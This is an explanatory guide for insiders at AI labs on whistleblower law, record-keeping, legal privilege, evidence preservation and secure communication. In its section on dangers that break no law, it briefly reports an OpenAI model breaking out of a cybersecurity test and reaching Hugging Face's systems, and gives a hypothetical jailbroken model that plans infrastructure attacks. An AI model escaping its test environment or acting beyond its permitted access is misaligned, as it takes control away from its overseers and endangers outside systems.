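# Record-Keeping and Security Advice for Whistleblowers at AI Labs

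## Who advises AI lab insiders, and why do they need advice of their own?

Whistleblowing guidance for AI workers is a small body of published advice for insiders who see something worrying at a company that builds advanced AI. Insiders here are current or former employees, contractors and advisers with non-public knowledge of the company. Lawyers and a handful of non-profit organisations wrote nearly all of the guidance, most of it since 2024. It covers practical matters such as what to write down, which phone to use, when to see a lawyer and which documents to leave alone.

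Few of these readers have proof of a crime. More often, an engineer has seen a model do something dangerous in a test, or noticed that the company released a product without a safety check it had promised to run. The engineer cannot tell how serious the problem is, and another team may already have dealt with it. It is also unclear whether the problem breaks any law and whom the engineer may lawfully tell. Asking around is risky because the facts are confidential and the people best able to judge them mostly work for the same employer or a competitor.

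### The legal terms

A protected disclosure is a report that the law forbids an employer to punish with retaliation such as dismissal or demotion. Protection depends on what the report contains, who receives it and whether the person making it reasonably believes it. The law can therefore protect someone who reports facts in a letter to a regulator but not someone who sends the same facts to a journalist.

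Non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) and trade secret law restrict what insiders can disclose. An NDA is a contract in which an employee promises not to share the company's confidential information. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect, such as a model's weights (the numbers that training produces). Anyone who wrongfully discloses a trade secret risks a lawsuit and criminal charges. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that since 2016, federal law has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

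Discovery and attorney-client privilege affect who can read what an insider writes. Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can demand the other's relevant records and subpoena records from people outside the case. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice from these demands. If an insider texts a friend to ask whether a test result looks bad, the company's lawyers may later read the text, but they generally cannot read the same question sent in confidence to the insider's own lawyer.

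### Dangers that break no law

Legislators wrote most whistleblower law to deal with lawbreaking, so it fits AI labs badly. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a routine safety test shows that a new model, after a little jailbreaking (prompting that gets around its safeguards), can plan and execute cyberattacks that would cripple critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company adds safeguards that its staff think anyone could evade, releases the model and publicly misstates the test results. Bullock and Arnold think it is highly uncertain whether this would be illegal, and they doubt that an employee who confidentially told a government agency would have any recourse if the company fired them.

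In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body.

The problem became public through a dispute over contracts, before any incident exposed it. In May 2024 news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing staff to sign very broad non-disclosure and non-disparagement terms or lose their vested equity, the company shares they had already earned. The terms would have barred them from criticising OpenAI indefinitely, even on the basis of public facts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, refused to sign and put about $2 million at risk, which AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative,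 gives as 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They objected to broad confidentiality agreements and to the limits of ordinary whistleblower protections, which cover illegal activity, while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. OpenAI's promise did not address the second complaint, and it did not fully settle the first because, as LawAI points out, the law that let OpenAI propose such terms had not changed.

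### What the law covers now

Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, so two California statutes matter most. The third row below is a federal bill.

| Law | Whom it covers | What the report must concern | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 (in force) | Employees in California, in any industry | A suspected violation of a local, state or federal law or regulation | A government agency; a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate |
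| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Employees of a frontier developer whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a "catastrophic risk", or a breach of SB 53 itself | The state Attorney General; a federal authority; a superior; another covered employee with authority to investigate |
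| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Current and former employees and independent contractors | A breach of federal law connected with AI; a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger"; certain security vulnerabilities | The US Attorney General, regulators and law enforcement; Congress; a superior, or a colleague with authority to act |

Section 1102.5 protects by far the most people, but not someone who reports a danger that breaks no rule. SB 53 covers some of these dangers, but only for a small group. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain listed kinds. These include help with making weapons of mass destruction and a model's escape from its developer's control. This part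 of the law doesn't protect a product engineer who finds the same alarming result as the safety team. An earlier draft covered contractors as well as employees. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Breaking a published safety promise can therefore now violate state law, and by its terms section 1102.5 should protect any California employee who reports such a violation. For most staff, this may matter more than SB 53's whistleblower clauses. But tens of millions of dollars in damage is far below the $1 billion threshold, so unless the attack could also injure more than 50 people, the insider in the imagined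 cyberattack case may still have no clear legal protection.

The answer also depends on location. Illinois protects any employee who reports, in good faith, a "substantial and specific danger" to employees or to public health or safety, according to LawAI. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as another state that protects more than reports of illegality. But the trade-secret immunity, like section 1102.5, depends on a suspected violation of law, so an insider who reports a lawful danger may be protected from dismissal and could still face a trade-secret claim over what the report reveals.

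The federal bill, U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would go further. Led by Senator Chuck Grassley with five co-sponsors from both parties, it would protect people who report serious dangers even if no one has broken a law, and no contract could waive its protections. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but find gaps. It would probably not cover researchers at outside organisations who test a lab's models under a partnership, because they are neither employees nor contractors of the lab. Gitau and colleagues also object to the bill's phrase about failing to respond appropriately, because an employer could point to any response, however cosmetic, and argue that the employee's report no longer qualified.

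The AI Whistleblower Protection Act appears still to be only a bill. Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025, and it went to the Senate's health, education, labor and pensions committee. PolicySoup's tracker page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, showed it there in July 2026 with no recorded activity. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of that bill and a Senate committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The final defence act is therefore the place to check for any late change. In September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published and signed a coalition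 letter to Senate leaders that mentioned whistleblower protections among other measures that deserve attention, but not among its minimum demands.

Another gap is that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency to which an insider might report misleading claims about a product, has no comprehensive whistleblower programme. Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) announced a proposal in October to create protections and rewards for FTC whistleblowers.

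### Where the advice comes from

General handbooks for employees of any industry came first. Devine and Maassarani published *The Corporate Whistleblower's Survival Guide* in 2011, Kohn published *The New Whistleblower's Handbook* in 2017, and Schwartz published another in 2019. Ifeoma Ozoma, who had reported racism, sexism and wage discrimination at a technology company, created the Tech Worker Handbook in 2021. *Preparedness is Power* addresses everyone from senior engineers to warehouse staff and says the handbook is a collection of resources that does not tell readers to blow the whistle. The Signals Network, a non-profit that has supported whistleblowers since 2017, wrote the handbook's legal guide. Lioness, which helps workers tell their stories to the press, wrote the media guide, and the security specialist Matt Mitchell wrote the security guide with colleagues at Elite Strategy Global.

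Resources specifically for AI insiders date from 2024. AIWI, a Berlin non-profit called OAISIS at the time, offers education, a directory of lawyers and a service that puts insiders' questions to outside experts. It does not present its own conversations with insiders as privileged, and refers people to other organisations for privileged advice. Its *Get help with your legal fees* lists three that give free, privileged legal advice and allow an anonymous first consultation.

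LASST (Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology), which the litigator Tyler Whitmer founded in 2024, is the most specialised. Its fund pays legal costs in AI safety cases, including the cost of answering a subpoena, but covers only legal issues based in the United States. Relatives and journalists who support a whistleblower can also apply, according to AIWI's *LASST*. The Signals Network and Psst.org work internationally and can also help with living costs, security and mental health care. Insiders may need this funding because legal fees in retaliation cases are commonly $20,000 to $200,000, according to AIWI. Psst also runs the Safe, an online repository where it can match one worker's concern with another's. According to Psst's *About US*, workers can get help without having to go "full 'whistleblower'". Psst's staff include a director admitted to the California bar, an attorney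 licensed in Washington, D.C. and New York, and non-lawyers. Because privilege depends on seeking legal advice from a lawyer, an insider has good reason to ask at first contact who is replying and in what capacity.

The organisations that advise AI lab insiders are closely connected. Psst's executive director and staff attorney both came from The Signals Network's whistleblower programme, and another Psst founder co-founded Lioness. Agreement among their guides is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the organisations were independent.

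### Asking without telling

AIWI built its question service, Third Opinion, for the engineer who does not yet know whether there is anything to report. OAISIS's *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (2024) describes people who see something troubling and have no trusted, confidential way to check their professional instincts. The process runs as follows:

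1. The insider submits a question through a secure form, anonymously and without confidential information.
2. AIWI vets the question, and the two sides together pick independent experts suited to it.
3. AIWI puts the question to those experts in confidence and passes their answers back through an anonymous, end-to-end encrypted tool, meaning that only sender and recipient can read the messages.
4. The insider decides whether to stop there. AIWI hopes that many will, with their worry settled.
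5. If the worry remains, AIWI helps find a lawyer and, where needed, money. Where the law permits, it introduces the experts to the lawyer.

Suppose the engineer's team has found that a model can complete most of a network attack once someone has jailbroken it. The engineer could ask security researchers whether a filter on incoming prompts is an adequate safeguard for any model with that ability, without naming the model, the company or the score. If three researchers say yes, the matter may end there, without an accusation or a risk to anyone's career. The engineer does not first have to decide whether the conduct is illegal, as they would under a statute like section 1102.5.

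The drawback is that the experts judge a general question without seeing the facts. Their answer is only as good as the engineer's paraphrase, and a paraphrase precise enough to be useful may itself reveal something confidential. On its page about legal fees, AIWI tells insiders to contact a lawyer before taking any action and notes that a lawyer can consult technical experts under privilege, yet its Third Opinion service puts the experts first. That order probably does little harm for a broad question, but the lawyer should come first once a question depends on confidential details.

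### What past cases can tell an insider

In 2026 AIWI published a collection of 22 cases, chosen from more than 70 it reviewed. Six concern named people: Kokotajlo and the Right to Warn signatories, Frances Haugen (Facebook), Jack Poulson and Timnit Gebru (both Google), Lukasz Krupski (Tesla) and Shane Jones (Microsoft). The other 16 are anonymous disclosures made through journalists between March 2025 and February 2026.

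AIWI found that people in the named cases tried internal channels before going outside, and that some change at the company followed in every case. Poulson spent about a month seeking answers inside Google about a censored search engine for China before resigning. Personal outcomes varied widely. Three of the six later founded organisations, and one still works for the same employer. Krupski won two legal cases and about £10,000 but remains unemployed.

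This doesn't show whether internal reporting works, because an employee whose manager fixed the problem would never have become a public case, and neither would one who gave up after the first rebuff. The perfect record of company-level change is skewed in a similar way, because cases that changed nothing attract less notice. Only Kokotajlo's case comes from a company whose main business is frontier AI. AIWI worked from public sources, did not contact the companies, and did not hear back from every individual it approached.

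The anonymous cases are closer to today's labs. Six are from OpenAI and five from xAI, though those counts may reflect where journalists have sources as much as where the problems are. All 16 people or groups went to the press, a channel that neither California statute nor the federal bill protects. Their main defence was anonymity, which can fail. One of the 16 reports, from February 2026, describes OpenAI's security team using a custom version of ChatGPT, with access to staff Slack messages, email and documents, to work out which employees had seen information that later leaked.

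## What should an insider write down, and who could later read it?

AIWI's anonymous sources depended on staying unidentified, but an insider who raises a concern by name, or whose employer works out who they are, has to be able to show what happened and when. The guides recommend contemporaneous notes, which are dated records written during an event or soon after it. The Tech Worker Handbook's *Documenting Evidence* advises taking notes in the moment instead of trying to recreate memories later. Legal disputes can last for years, and by then the insider will have forgotten details and will have a stake in remembering events a certain way. A note written the same evening is harder to dismiss as influenced by the lawsuit.

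Notes matter most in a retaliation case, where the employee has to connect a punishment to a report. Employers rarely admit the connection, so the employee has to show it through the order of events: the employee saw a problem, reported it, a manager learned of the report, and the punishment followed. A manager who wrote a damning review without knowing about the report can't have written it in response to the report. The Handbook suggests logging the dates of the misconduct, of any internal attempt to address it, and of any retaliation. An insider should also record when each decision-maker learned of the report.

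Dates also matter in California because Labor Code 98.6 creates a presumption of retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report protected by section 1102.5, and the employer then has to rebut that presumption. But an honest record can also defeat a claim. If the notes show that a manager was already planning in May to cut a researcher's role, the researcher's report in June did not cause the plan.

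A date at the top of a file proves little, because anyone can type one. A copy sent to a lawyer the same day is better evidence of when the author wrote the file. Psst's Safe also offers a private, dated deposit.

### The five-part template

The Tech Worker Handbook's *Note Taking and Record Keeping* has a five-part sample template. The template predates any laws specific to AI labs, so the right-hand column adds what an insider at a lab would need.

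| What the template asks for | What to add at an AI lab |
|---|---|
| What happened, with dates, times, names and positions | The model version, and the test or release decision concerned |
| Any conversations about it, with the same details | Whom the insider told, and what they answered |
| Why it is a concern, whom it could affect, and whether it breaks a law, a regulation, a company policy or a duty to inform shareholders | The published safety commitment at stake, since breaking one may now violate SB 53 |
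| Why the writer is in a position to know, and when they found out | Whether assessing risk is part of the writer's job, which decides whether SB 53's whistleblower clauses apply |
| What messages or other evidence exist | Where the document is kept, instead of a copy of it |

The same page quotes Devine and Maassarani, who say that one of the biggest mistakes whistleblowers make is failing to keep close, contemporaneous records. They advise keeping the diary straightforward and leaving out speculation, personal opinions and animosity towards colleagues. An insult helps the employer argue that the complaint comes from a grudge, and one wrong guess about a motive makes the accurate entries easier to doubt.

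To reconcile this advice with the template's third part, insiders can leave out their opinions of people and keep their reasons for thinking that a decision was dangerous or unlawful. Those reasons are opinions too, but legal protection depends partly on a reasonable belief, so a record of the belief and its grounds is useful evidence.

Devine and Maassarani also recommend a separate timeline, a list of dated milestones that a lawyer or an investigator can read quickly. The legal guide in The Signals Network's *The Tech Worker Handbook* suggests preparing one, along with a concise summary of the case, before the first interview with a prospective lawyer.

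### A bad entry and a better one

Suppose a safety researcher learns in a meeting that the company is about to release a model without one of its promised tests. An angry entry might read:

> Tuesday. R.K. killed the bio eval because all R.K. cares about is launch day. Leadership has been lying to the public for months and everyone knows it. This model could kill thousands. Here are the scores from the dashboard: (a pasted table of results). If they push me out, the press gets everything.

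The researcher could have written this instead:

> I am writing this at home at 6.40 p.m. on Tuesday 9 June 2026. R.K. (head of product), L.M. (head of evaluations) and I attended the launch meeting at 2 p.m. today. L.M. said the team had not run the biosecurity evaluation on the new model. R.K. said, "We'll do it after launch." I said that section 4 of our published safety framework requires it before release. R.K. said they would ask the legal team. I have not seen a waiver and don't know whether one exists. I run the cybersecurity evaluations and attend this meeting every week. At 3.15 p.m. I emailed L.M. to ask whether the launch would wait. The minutes and the evaluation tracker are in the team's launch folder.

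The first entry would be little help to the researcher's lawyer. In it, the researcher leaves out who was in the room and what anyone said, and states a guess about R.K.'s motive as fact. Pasting in the scores may breach an NDA or expose a trade secret, and the employer could present the entry's last sentence as a threat. In the second entry, the researcher separates what they heard from what they don't know. They also record the time of the email to L.M., the internal report that any later retaliation claim would depend on. A lawyer can use this entry's last sentence to ask for the right documents in discovery.

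Even the better entry carries some risk. The fact that a lab skipped a test is probably confidential, and an NDA may forbid the researcher to keep it in a private notebook. A lawyer can say how much detail is safe, but if the researcher waits weeks for an appointment, the entry will no longer be a record made at the time. A sensible compromise is to write a short factual entry that day, leave out technical results, and keep it off the employer's devices.

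### Notes for a lawyer and notes for work

The insider should assume that the employer's lawyers will read the notes. A private diary is not exempt from discovery if it is relevant to the case.

Mary Inman, a whistleblower lawyer quoted in the Tech Worker Handbook, describes a partial exception. Whistleblower lawyers ask clients to take contemporaneous notes, and Inman says those notes are "arguably protected" because the client made them at the attorney's direction. Notes that an employee takes as an ordinary part of doing their job are probably not protected.

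US law broadly supports Inman's distinction, and it also supports the word "arguably". Two separate protections are involved:

- **Attorney-client privilege** probably covers a note that the researcher writes for the lawyer and sends to the lawyer. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), however, the Supreme Court held that the privilege covers the communication and not the underlying facts. The company's lawyers can still ask the researcher under oath what R.K. said in the meeting.
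- **Work-product protection**, in Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, covers documents that a party or its representative prepares in anticipation of litigation. In federal court, notes can therefore qualify even if no lawyer asked for them. But a judge can order a party to hand over factual notes if the other side has a substantial need for them and can't get the equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship. California's own rule centres on the attorney's work, so an insider's unprompted notes have a weaker claim in state court.

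Handing old notes to a lawyer doesn't make them privileged. In *Fisher v. United States* (1976), the Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege does not protect existing papers that a client gives to a lawyer if an opponent could have obtained them from the client. If an insider keeps a work log for two years and then hires a lawyer, the company can probably still demand the log.

Privilege also conflicts with using the notes as evidence. If the researcher wants a court to rely on them, the other side will get to see them, and the researcher usually can't show the helpful pages and withhold the rest on the same subject. It therefore makes sense to keep a factual chronology that the researcher is willing to let an opponent read, and to put doubts, fears and questions of strategy in separate messages to the lawyer.

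The rules of evidence are another reason to write for a hostile reader. In federal court, an opponent can introduce an insider's notes directly, but the insider generally can't submit them as proof that the contents are true, because that would be hearsay. The insider can use the notes to refresh a fading memory or, in some cases, read them aloud if the memory is gone.

### Friends and support groups

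US law has no general privilege for friends or for volunteers at a support group. A subpoena under Rule 45 of the federal rules can require them to testify and hand over messages. Neither a promise of confidentiality nor encryption creates a privilege. Encryption can stop others from intercepting a message, but a subpoena can still reach the copy on the friend's phone.

Attorney-client privilege can cover confidential conversations with a support organisation's staff lawyer, or with a non-lawyer who works for the insider's own lawyer. But forwarding a lawyer's email to a friend can end its privilege. Separate privileges can protect confidential conversations with a spouse or a psychotherapist.

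This makes some of the Handbook's other advice harder to follow. In the legal guide, Erika Cheung, who helped expose the blood-testing company Theranos, suggests seeking a consensus among family and close friends so that they understand how they will be affected. Few people could go through a dispute like this alone, but an insider can discuss the possible loss of income or a visa without describing the evaluation the company skipped.

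### Two private records in Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a non-profit to a for-profit company made two private records public. Neither author was a whistleblower reporting to an outside body, but lawyers could use the same methods on an insider's notes.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote the first in 2023, shortly before the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The 52-page memo accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever testified about it under oath in October 2025, and a user of the forum LessWrong posted a copy of the testimony as *ilya sutskever deposition transcript*. Sutskever said that the independent directors had asked for supporting screenshots, and that most or all of them came from another executive, Mira Murati. He sent the memo by a form of disappearing email because he was worried about leaks, but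 it still became Exhibit 19.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, used the memo to establish what Sutskever had thought of Altman and that he had wanted the board to dismiss him. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, used it to show how little of it Sutskever had witnessed. Sutskever wrote that Altman had been pushed out of a previous job. He had heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with a third person, and he had not checked it with that person. He had not checked a similar claim about OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, either: "It didn't occur to me." The memo also covered whether a model had to go before the company's safety board. Sutskever conceded that he knew Altman's position only second-hand and did not know whether the model had been through the review. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

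This exchange is the best available argument for the template's fourth part. Second-hand information can still go in the notes, and Sutskever himself called it an invitation for further investigation. The note should include who supplied it and whether the writer has checked it.

Sutskever also wrote a memo about Brockman and testified that his lawyers had a copy. When his lawyer stopped him from answering further questions about copies, Molo objected that giving documents to counsel "doesn't make them privileged". This was one side's argument, not a ruling, but it is consistent with *Fisher*.

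The second record was Brockman's personal journal. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reported that Molo questioned Brockman at the May 2026 trial about a 2017 entry, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Atkins's *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'* (2026) says Brockman wrote it days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a non-profit. Brockman defended the journal and testified that he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a non-profit, according to Yuan's *Personal diary of OpenAI’s Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit* (2026). The jury appears to have ruled against Musk, based on a headline in the news aggregator Feedbagel's *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman testifies in Musk v. Altman trial*, but Brockman still had to explain a private thought about money in court. An insider who muses in a diary about a whistleblower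 reward or a book deal could face similar questioning.

### Deleting messages

The Tech Worker Handbook gives conflicting advice about deletion. Its *Digital Security* tells readers who have shared sensitive information online to "promptly eliminate any evidence of the communication", delete related documents and clear their search history. But on the Handbook's evidence page, Inman warns insiders, "Don't delete any evidence", including documents that make them look bad, and adds that tampering with evidence is illegal.

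The security advice is meant to stop an employer from tracing a source, whereas Inman is thinking of what happens once lawyers are involved. The advice is unreliable even for its own purpose, because a forensic examination may recover what the user deleted, according to a note on the same page.

In US federal courts, a duty to preserve relevant evidence begins when someone reasonably expects a lawsuit, which can be well before anyone files one. It binds the person who may sue as well as the company. There is no exact starting point, but the duty probably already applies to an insider who is asking a lawyer about a retaliation claim, and to anyone who has received a subpoena. An insider who claims work-product protection for notes from June is saying that they anticipated litigation by then, and will struggle to explain why they deleted messages in July.

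If electronic evidence is permanently lost because a party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it, Rule 37(e) lets the judge order measures to repair the harm. If the party meant to deprive the other side of the evidence, the judge can tell the jury to presume that it was unfavourable to that party, or can dismiss the case. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison, and the law can apply even before the investigation begins.

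Using disappearing messages is therefore lawful in ordinary life but dangerous in a dispute. A timer switched on the day after a complaint to a manager looks much worse than one used on every chat for years. Once the duty to preserve evidence begins, the insider needs to turn the timer off for any relevant conversation and keep the existing messages. The "clean up" advice does not suit most readers of a whistleblowing guide, because people preparing to report an employer often have reason to expect a legal fight. They should ask a lawyer before deleting anything, including old social media posts, which the security page also suggests scrubbing.

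### Recording meetings

A recording would settle what R.K. said in the launch meeting, but making one could be a crime. Federal law and many states follow a one-party rule, which lets people record a conversation they take part in, as long as they aren't doing it to commit a crime or other legal wrong. Other states require everyone's consent. The Handbook explains the difference in general terms and tells readers to ask a lawyer about their own state.

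In California, Penal Code 632 makes it a crime to record a confidential conversation without the consent of every party, even for someone taking part in it. An offender can be fined up to $2,500 per violation and jailed. People who were recorded can sue, and the recording is generally inadmissible in a civil case. The law allows an exception for gathering evidence of certain serious crimes, such as extortion and bribery, but a skipped safety test is not one of them. The researcher should instead write down what R.K. said as soon as the meeting ends. If the company made its own recording or transcript, the researcher can note where it is.

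Leaving a device behind to record other people is illegal even under the one-party rule, because none of the people talking has agreed to it. Federal prosecutors have charged an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, with this kind of interception. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced his arrest on 9 October. According to the complaint, OpenAI staff found a recorder on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room that Alfozan had no authority to use.

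Alfozan, who is presumed innocent, has pleaded not guilty to the single count, which carries up to five years in prison. His trial begins on 20 January 2027, according to *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026). Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage. On 24 November a judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond and said, "There is no spy story that we’re talking about right now", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Prosecutors had responded to his request for release by saying he was wrong to presume their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

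No one appears to have claimed that Alfozan was trying to expose wrongdoing. The complaint does not say why he might have wanted the recordings, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Even a public-interest motive would probably not be a defence, since the federal wiretap law has no exception for whistleblowers.

Prosecutors are also relying on questions that they say Alfozan typed into AI tools. ABC News reported that the complaint cites his queries about meeting rooms and calendars to a workplace productivity tool, and The Jerusalem Post described alleged questions about building a recorder, asked through his wife's chatbot account. An insider who asks a chatbot, rather than a lawyer, whether a manager's decision was illegal creates a similar record.

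## Which devices and channels do the guides recommend, and what do they protect against?

The safety researcher from the launch meeting now wants to consult a lawyer without the employer knowing. AIWI's *The AI insider's OpSec & Privacy Toolkit* starts with a threat model, which sets out what needs protecting, from whom, and how. The researcher could answer its four questions like this:

| AIWI's question | The researcher's answer |
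|---|---|
| What important assets do I have? | The fact that the researcher is looking for a lawyer, and whatever they tell the lawyer |
| Who might try to compromise them? | The company's security staff now, and its lawyers if there is a lawsuit |
| How could they compromise them? | Logs on company laptops, accounts and networks; work software on a personal phone; a colleague who talks |
| What can I do to stop them or make it harder? | Use a phone and an account that the company doesn't control, and tell nobody at work |

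These answers are short because the researcher isn't sending documents to anyone and the company has no leak to investigate. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, a non-profit that maintains secure tools for journalists' sources, suggests also asking how likely the organisation is to investigate and how much it could spend. A frontier lab could spend a great deal, but it has little reason to investigate until something makes it suspicious. The main danger is a record that the company collects automatically and finds later.

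### What an employer can see

A company administers its own laptops, so it can record which sites an employee visits, which files they open and, with some software, what they type. Encrypted messaging doesn't prevent this, because monitoring software can capture messages on the screen. The company also controls work email, chat and shared documents, even when the employee opens them on a personal device. Mitchell's *Security* adds that companies can monitor phone logs and printing records, and that employees often agree to this monitoring in their contracts.

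A personal phone normally exposes much less. If it joins the office Wi-Fi, the company can generally see which websites it contacts, but usually not the content of encrypted pages. If it has work software installed, many products keep work apps separate and can't read personal messages, but others can log activity more widely. Few employees know which kind they have.

The guides agree that insiders should not use anything their employer controls to look for help, but they disagree about which devices to avoid. Psst asks visitors to leave its site if their device has any employer software installed. It also tells anyone on a work device to clear the browser's cache, which won't remove a record of the visit from the company's own logs. AIWI goes further and rules out personal devices that the owner has used for work or carries into the workplace.

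Taken literally, AIWI's rule excludes almost every lab employee's everyday phone. Psst's rule suits the researcher better, because a phone with no work software doesn't start sending data to the company when its owner takes it to the office, as long as it stays off the office Wi-Fi. Someone who once used the phone for work should check it for leftover accounts and management software.

### Losing privilege on a work device

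A researcher who messages a lawyer from a company device can also lose attorney-client privilege, even if nobody at the company reads the messages at the time. The Tech Worker Handbook explains that privilege requires a "reasonable expectation of privacy", which an employee who has accepted a monitoring policy may not have.

In *Holmes v. Petrovich Development Company* (2011), a California appeals court held that an employee had waived privilege by emailing her own lawyer through her employer's system. The company had told her that email was not private, that it might monitor messages and that the system was for business only, according to Hinshaw & Culbertson's *California Court of Appeal Holds Privilege Waived When Employee E-Mails Attorney* (2011). Logikcull's *A Company's Computer Policy May Destroy Attorney-Client Privilege* describes a case involving the retailer Zara in which a New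 York appeals court took a similar view of personal use of a company laptop.

BCLP's *Court ruling highlights confidentiality risks for non-employee directors* lists four factors that many courts weigh when deciding whether messages on company systems stay privileged: whether the company bans personal use, whether it monitors use, whether third parties have a right of access, and whether the employee knew the policy. K&L Gates' *In re High-Tech Employee Antitrust Litig* (2013) summarizes a federal case in Northern California in which the factors were evenly split. The court upheld privilege, partly because there was no evidence of actual monitoring. An employee of a lab that searches staff messages for leaks could hardly count on the same result.

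The Handbook gives a Signal text and a direct message on Twitter as examples of private ways to reach a lawyer. Twitter, now X, is a bad choice for xAI employees because it belongs to the same corporate group as their employer. A personal Gmail account has the same problem for Google DeepMind employees. Technology companies restrict staff access to customers' messages, but these restrictions have failed before. Court papers in 2014 revealed that Microsoft had searched a blogger's Hotmail account to identify an employee who was leaking its software. Microsoft then promised to refer such cases to law enforcement.

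### What encrypted messaging protects

AIWI and the Freedom of the Press Foundation both recommend Signal, a free app with end-to-end encryption. Signal can't read users' messages and keeps only their phone number, sign-up date and last active date, according to the Foundation. A subpoena to Signal would therefore produce very little. Usernames let people make contact without sharing a phone number, though the Foundation warns that Signal is not designed for complete anonymity.

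Encrypted email services such as Proton Mail and Tuta protect the text of messages between their own users. A message to a law firm's ordinary address is sent as ordinary email unless the sender adds a password, as AIWI recommends. Even then, the email providers can see the addresses and times, and often the subject line.

AIWI tells insiders to assume that metadata, which includes who contacted whom and when, is never private. This matters less to the researcher than to a journalist's source, because the employer ordinarily can't get metadata from Signal or a phone company without a subpoena, and the fact that someone consulted a lawyer is generally not privileged anyway.

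Encryption also can't protect the devices at either end. Spyware on the researcher's phone can read a message after the app decrypts it, and so can monitoring software on a work laptop where the researcher has linked Signal's desktop app. The recipient can also show the message to someone else. Disappearing messages reduce these risks, but the researcher can't keep using them once the duty to preserve evidence begins.

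An ordinary call from a personal phone would be enough for a first conversation with a lawyer. Privilege doesn't depend on encryption, and the employer can't listen to the call unless the caller is within earshot of colleagues.

### When Tor adds something

AIWI distinguishes privacy, where only the intended people see the data, from anonymity, where a person acts without a persistent identifier. A researcher needs privacy from their employer. Anonymity towards a lawyer is useful for a first call at most, because the lawyer needs a client's name to check for conflicts of interest.

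Tor Browser provides some anonymity by passing traffic through a chain of computers around the world. This hides the visitor's network address from the website, and hides which website they visited from whoever runs the local network. The network's operator can still see that someone is using Tor, so the Freedom of the Press Foundation advises against using it at work.

Tor is most useful when someone wants to hide their identity from the service they are contacting. AIWI gives the example of Tom, an employee of the fictional Omega AI Labs, who uses Tor on his own computer to ask the Third Opinion service, "Should my lab publish their model evals?" Tor hides Tom's IP address, and his question leaves out the lab's name and plans. If he had included them, the service might have been able to identify him despite Tor.

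### How much of AIWI's list does someone need?

AIWI's toolkit includes far more precautions than Tom's set-up. Strong passwords and disk encryption make sense for everyone, but AIWI also recommends opting out of data brokers, keeping a separate laptop for whistleblowing and buying burner phones. For people worried that their internet provider can see them using Tor, it recommends connecting to a café's Wi-Fi from outside to avoid the café's cameras.

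Most of this advice is for people who plan to send material anonymously and expect a determined search for the source. AIWI says that security needs differ and grades some measures by how much anonymity they offer, but it doesn't say which readers need which measures. For someone who only wants advice, the full list is excessive. Following it could take days and delay the call to the lawyer, and each unfamiliar tool adds a chance of error. An up-to-date personal phone with a strong passcode and no work software, used on mobile data or home Wi-Fi, protects against nearly everything in the researcher's threat model.

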